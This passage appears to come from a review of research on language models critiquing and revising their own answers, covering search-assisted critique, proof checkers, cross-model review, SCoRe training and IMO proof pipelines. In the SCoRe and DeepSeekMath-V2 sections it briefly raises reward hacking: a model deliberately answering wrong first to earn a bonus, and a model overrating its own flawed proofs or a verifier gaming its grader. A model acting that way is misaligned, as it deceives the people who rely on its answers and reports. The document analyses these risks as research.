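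| Procedure | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with written reasoning | 51.8 | 72.9 | 32.7 |
| Vote over ten answers | 52.6 | 75.4 | 35.8 |
| Searching while answering | 52.0 | 63.7 | 39.1 |
| Critique without search | 55.2 | 73.5 | 33.1 |
| Critique with search | 62.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 |

Critique added 2.2 to 10.2 points to the score of a single answer when ChatGPT could use the search engine, and 0.4 to 3.4 points when it had to write the evidence itself. Critique with search also beat searching while answering, so the gain didn't come only from access to Google. It beat the vote on two of the three sets, but the two methods did not use equal resources, since the vote used ten answers and the critique loop used up to three revisions plus searches.

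The tool mattered less in mathematics. ChatGPT wrote programs to solve grade-school problems. Its accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.2% when it could see what the programs did, and to 77.0% when it couldn't. Running a program shows what it calculates, which may not be what the question asked for. The test in the café example is more useful because it includes the right answer for one case.

Proof checkers give much stronger evidence. Lean, for example, checks every step of a proof written in its formal language and reports where a step fails. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes two systems that use Lean to solve problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. AxiomProver proved all 12 problems from the 2025 competition. Aleph Prover splits a problem into parts, checks them in Lean and revises its plan. With GPT-5.2, it solved 668 of the 672 problems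 in the PutnamBench collection.

We can't tell from these totals how many problems the same models would have solved by writing fresh proofs until one passed. A proof can also pass while relying on a disallowed assumption, so careful users run another program to check the assumptions and confirm that the proof proves the intended statement. Still, a checker can catch a mistake that every reviewer makes, just as running the software in Refute-or-Promote showed that the supposed OpenSSL flaw wasn't real.

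### Correct feedback that fails

Even a correct critique may not lead to a correct answer. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model answer questions and another, GPT-4.1 mini, critique its wrong answers. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct answer and, where one existed, a full solution. Software removed the final answer from each critique before the first model read it. The first model then tried again, up to ten times, with a new critique after each wrong answer.

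The content of the critiques clearly helped. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024 with these critiques, 26.7 points more than when it learned only that its answer was wrong. But even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below the score that the researchers estimated they could have reached by using all the feedback. Another model, o4-mini, sorted the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never corrected. It attributed between 63% and 100% of them, depending on the test, to Claude failing to use good feedback. (The 100% figures come from tests with few remaining errors, such as AIME.)

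On multiple-choice questions with four options, models often returned to the same one or two options, even though they could have succeeded by the fourth try by crossing off each rejected option. The researchers then had two Llama models write 25 answers at a time and discarded any answer that had already failed. This helped but didn't close the gap. They also found that neither a model's confidence nor its familiarity with the topic explained which errors persisted.

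The researchers used the answer key to decide when to stop in this experiment, so a user without one should expect smaller gains. They compared better feedback with worse feedback, but did not compare ten rounds of critique with a vote over ten fresh answers.

More recent models do much better when the feedback is exact. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing tasks with rules that software can check, such as using a set number of words and keeping certain phrases. After each draft, the software listed every broken rule and, for length, how many words to add or cut. The models could revise up to eight times. The table shows completion rates for some of the models.

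| Model | Exact length | Required words | Combined rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

Size explains only part of the difference, since Llama 3.1 8B beat a Qwen model four times as large. Llama also succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often than three other small models when all four revised identical drafts, so better first drafts don't explain the difference. In 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the kind of task, the model repeated an earlier draft word for word.

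Prompting alone is enough to make the strongest models act on a precise complaint about length or wording. This may not apply to reasoning, because repairing a flawed argument is harder than cutting twelve words. Every model had the same number of revisions, but the experiment didn't test whether nine fresh drafts, each checked by the software, would have done as well.

### Review by another model

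When no test or document is available, another model can act as the critic. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answer 100 olympiad mathematics problems once, then had three models review the answers. The reviewers were Gemini itself, gpt-oss-20b (an open model from OpenAI), and Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. If a reviewer rejected an answer, Gemini read the critique and revised the answer once.

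| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Repaired | Spoiled | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | | 52 |
| Gemini itself | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

The 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b is statistically reliable. The 6-point gain with self-review could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two final scores.

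Gemini rejected more of the wrong answers than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 18 of the right ones, or a third. This did little damage only because Gemini kept 15 of those 18 answers when it revised. If it had replaced all 18, its score would have fallen from 52 to 43.

Tanveer distinguishes between choosing which answers to reject and repairing them. The reviewers clearly differed in which answers they rejected, but it is less clear that some reviewers' critiques led to better repairs than others'. Gemini corrected 9 of the 35 answers it changed after its own critiques and 12 of the 24 it changed after critiques from gpt-oss-20b, a difference that could be due to chance. A reviewer that rejects only the clearest errors may also be selecting the ones that are easiest to fix.

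Some of the bad critiques were very convincing. Gemini rejected a correct answer of 17 on a problem about circles through sets of three points. It cited a real theorem about the nine-point circle that didn't support its objection, and changed the answer to 7. On a problem about bishops on a chessboard, Gemini stated a formula without justification and got 42 instead of 38. Llama made the opposite mistake, approving a final answer of 6 when the right answer was 133. It praised the solution for correctly identifying a region and calculating its area, but had only restated the solution in confident language without checking it. Tanveer chose these examples for clarity, so they don't show how common such critiques are.

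The experiment did not compare review with a vote among several answers using the same number of tokens. Self-review used about 3.3 times as many tokens as a single answer, and review by gpt-oss-20b used about 5.3 times as many, enough for five answers and a vote. The reviewers also received only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which may have caused some false alarms. In addition, 16% of the reviews by gpt-oss-20b hit a usage limit and counted as approvals, so it might have caught more errors without the limit.

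#### The model that has to act on it

A correct critique does not always lead to a correction. Tanveer describes another experiment, *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026), on 4,181 mathematics problems. Its dedicated reviewer was more precise than a group discussion (0.86 against 0.64), but the team with the reviewer did worse because useful critiques were less likely to change the answer.

How much a critique helps also depends on which model revises. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on writing tasks by changing the critic and the reviser separately. When a larger model wrote the critique and the reviser stayed the same, a judge rated the critique higher, but the revised text improved little more on average. When a larger model revised using the same critique, it followed the critique more closely and the text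 improved more.

A larger model might also improve a text more without any critique. But the result with a fixed reviser is a good reason not to choose a critic by how impressive its comments look. A comment can be correct but too abstract for the reviser to use.

Kim and colleagues then trained a critic with 8 billion parameters for one reviser. They rewarded critiques that identified a real weakness, that the reviser followed, and that improved the part of the text they addressed. This critic was more useful than a critic with 120 billion parameters that lacked this training. Language models judged all these results, and the researchers did not compare revision with choosing the best of several fresh drafts.

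*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) made critiques easier to act on by training a model to turn each one into a specific edit, such as adding a missing step. GPT-5 judged that 73% of the revised answers had improved and about 7% had got worse. However, it scored each revision on the criterion the revision was meant to improve, so some answers judged to have improved could have got worse in other ways.

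#### A fresh context or a different model

If the earlier conversation keeps a model repeating its answer, clearing it might help. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* tested this on models that had started repeating themselves in the exact-length tasks. Jiang and colleagues removed the earlier drafts and feedback but kept the current draft and its error report. Llama 3.1 8B became 42 percentage points more likely to stop repeating itself on its next try, and GLM-4 9B became 49 points more likely. Yet their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 22% and 8%. With three other models on the other kinds of task, clearing the history sometimes made repetition more likely.

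Tanveer's self-review also used a partly fresh context, because the reviewer saw only the problem and the end of the solution. It still rejected 18 correct answers, while a different model, gpt-oss-20b, rejected one. This suggests that using a different model helps more than using a fresh copy of the same one, but the two reviewers may also differ in ability. A cleaner test would have two equally able models from different developers each review their own answers and the other's.

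### Training a model to revise

A model could also learn to revise well. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of wrong answers followed by right ones, but this failed for two reasons.

The first is that the examples came from an older version of the model. Training improved the model's corrections of those old answers but made it worse at correcting its new answers. The second is that the model can learn to leave its answers alone. When the researchers added examples in which a right answer stayed right, one version of the model neither fixed any wrong answers nor spoiled any right ones.

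Their method, SCoRe, has the model practise on its own answers and rewards improvement between the first attempt and the second. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong. Apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the reward is:

reward = r₁ + r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁)

Without the last term, correcting a wrong answer and changing a right answer to a wrong one both earn a reward of 1. If α is 2, the correction earns 3 and the change to a wrong answer earns −1. Two right answers earn 2, and two wrong answers earn 0.

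The bonus rewards correcting a wrong answer more than being right both times, which could teach a model to get its first answer wrong. There was no sign of this on competition mathematics, where the model's first answers were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus. An earlier stage of training also helps keep the model revising its answers. It rewards only the second answer and keeps the first close to what the original model would have written.

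The table shows results on 500 competition problems. The recovery and harm rates are calculated from the published figures.

| Gemini 1.5 Flash | First answer right | Second answer right | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, simple prompt | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| No training, *Self-Refine* | 52.8% | 51.8% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| Training on wrong–right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
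| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Without training, both kinds of prompt lowered accuracy. The simple prompt said that there might be an error, which may be why the model changed so many correct answers to wrong ones. SCoRe's largest effect was to reduce the harm rate, so the model mainly learned when not to change an answer. Zhang's learned gates were meant to make the same decision with a separate classifier. The trained model's second answers were 11.8 points more accurate than the untrained model's first answers. Better first answers accounted for 7.4 of those points, and revision accounted for 4.4.

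Kumar and colleagues compared revision with voting alone, using the same number of solutions for each. Voting over 32 independent solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5. This is some of the best evidence that revision can beat voting alone, although the model was trained to revise and had more text to read when revising than when starting fresh.

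#### Reasoning models

Without such training, even reasoning models, which already re-examine their work, may gain little from self-critique. *Double-Checker* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked two of these models to criticise and revise their solutions to the AIME 2024 problems. Accuracy rose from 57.1% to 58.7% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 72.1% to 72.9% for one with 32 billion. The smaller model never wrote an informative critique, and the larger one did so in only 8.5% of cases.

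The researchers then trained both models on 1,730 examples, many of which contained critiques by stronger models that were told whether the answer was right. On AIME 2024, the smaller model scored 57.3% with its first answer, 62.7% after one round of critique and 66.5% after three. The same model scored 57.1% after ordinary training on the same problems, so the higher scores seem to come from learning to critique.

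The larger model improved mainly in its first answers, whose score rose from 72.1% to 77.7%. A round of critique added only about two points.

Xu and colleagues did not compare critique with a vote. But three rounds of critique brought the smaller model's total to 24,900 tokens, compared with 13,500 for the first answer alone. That is fewer tokens than two answers would use, and voting over two answers is no better than giving one, because there is no majority when they differ. A fairer comparison would be with a single answer allowed nearly twice as many tokens. This comparison matters because the original model scored 20.7% on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing. It may have left many answers unfinished or in the wrong format, and a second pass could fix that without finding any errors in the reasoning.

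### Olympiad proofs

The most impressive results for repeated critique come from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which school students write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each. As with essays, a simple majority vote doesn't work on proofs, so a system needs another way to choose between its attempts.

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) used only prompts. The model wrote a solution and improved it once. In a separate call, the same model acted as a strict examiner and listed errors and gaps in the argument without trying to fix them. The model could then review the list and delete false alarms before revising the solution. This loop continued until the solution passed five checks or was abandoned.

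The procedure solved five of the six problems from 2025 with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. In a separate evaluation, each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem and picked its own best, and the models scored 32%, 21% and 38% respectively. Outside evaluators also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university competition that year, where it scored 94.5% with the procedure and 57.7% without it.

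So prompting alone can work very well on proofs, at least with a strong model and a careful procedure. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from criticism. Huang and Yang ran the loop as many times as they needed, so they may have used much more compute than 32 solutions would take. Gemini also used nearly all of its allowed reasoning on the first draft of a typical problem, and each further step let it reason for longer.

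In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that when their model was prompted to write a proof and judge it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore trained the verifier first, using proofs that mathematicians had scored as 0, 0.5 or 1.

If the verifier were rewarded only for matching those scores, it could be rewarded for giving a bad proof the correct score of 0 while citing a fault that doesn't exist. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a second model that checks whether each alleged fault exists and justifies the score. Including this check in the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the second model also measured that quality, so the verifier may partly have learned to write critiques that this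 model rates highly.

They then trained the model that writes the proofs to assess its own work in the same way. The proof's score counted for 76% of the reward and the quality of the self-assessment for 24%. A model that wrote a worthless proof and described its faults accurately would receive a reward of 0.24, while one that called the same proof perfect would receive nothing. After this training, proofs improved as the model had more rounds to revise them.

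With much more computation, the model solved five of the six IMO problems from 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, according to mathematicians who checked the proofs. The search began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 critiques of each proof, or 4,096 critiques before the first revision. These results show what training and a very large amount of computation can do together, but they don't include a comparison with using the same amount of computation to generate fresh proofs.

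*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an open system from NVIDIA that scored 30 of 42 points from the official IMO graders, one more than a gold medal required. The system used three versions of one model, two of them with extra training on proofs, and had no proof checker or other tools. For each problem, it wrote 384 proofs in the first round and judged each one 16 times. If no proof got full marks from all 16 judgments, it revised the best ones using the critiques, for up to eight rounds. It had generated about 707 million tokens by the time it found all six proofs it submitted.

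Moshkov and colleagues also tested two ways of making more attempts. Doubling the number of attempts by one version of the model added little, while adding a second version solved problems that the first could not. The test didn't compare revising an answer with starting again, but it does suggest that even a differently trained version of the same model can help where more attempts by the first version do not.

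The versions still shared some errors with each other and with outside models. The system's own judges and an independent jury of models both estimated its total at about 32 points, because they gave too much credit to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6. The official graders gave each proof one point. The system kept working on both problems after the contest and eventually found a better proof for Problem 6, which mathematicians unofficially gave four points, but it never improved its proof for Problem 3.
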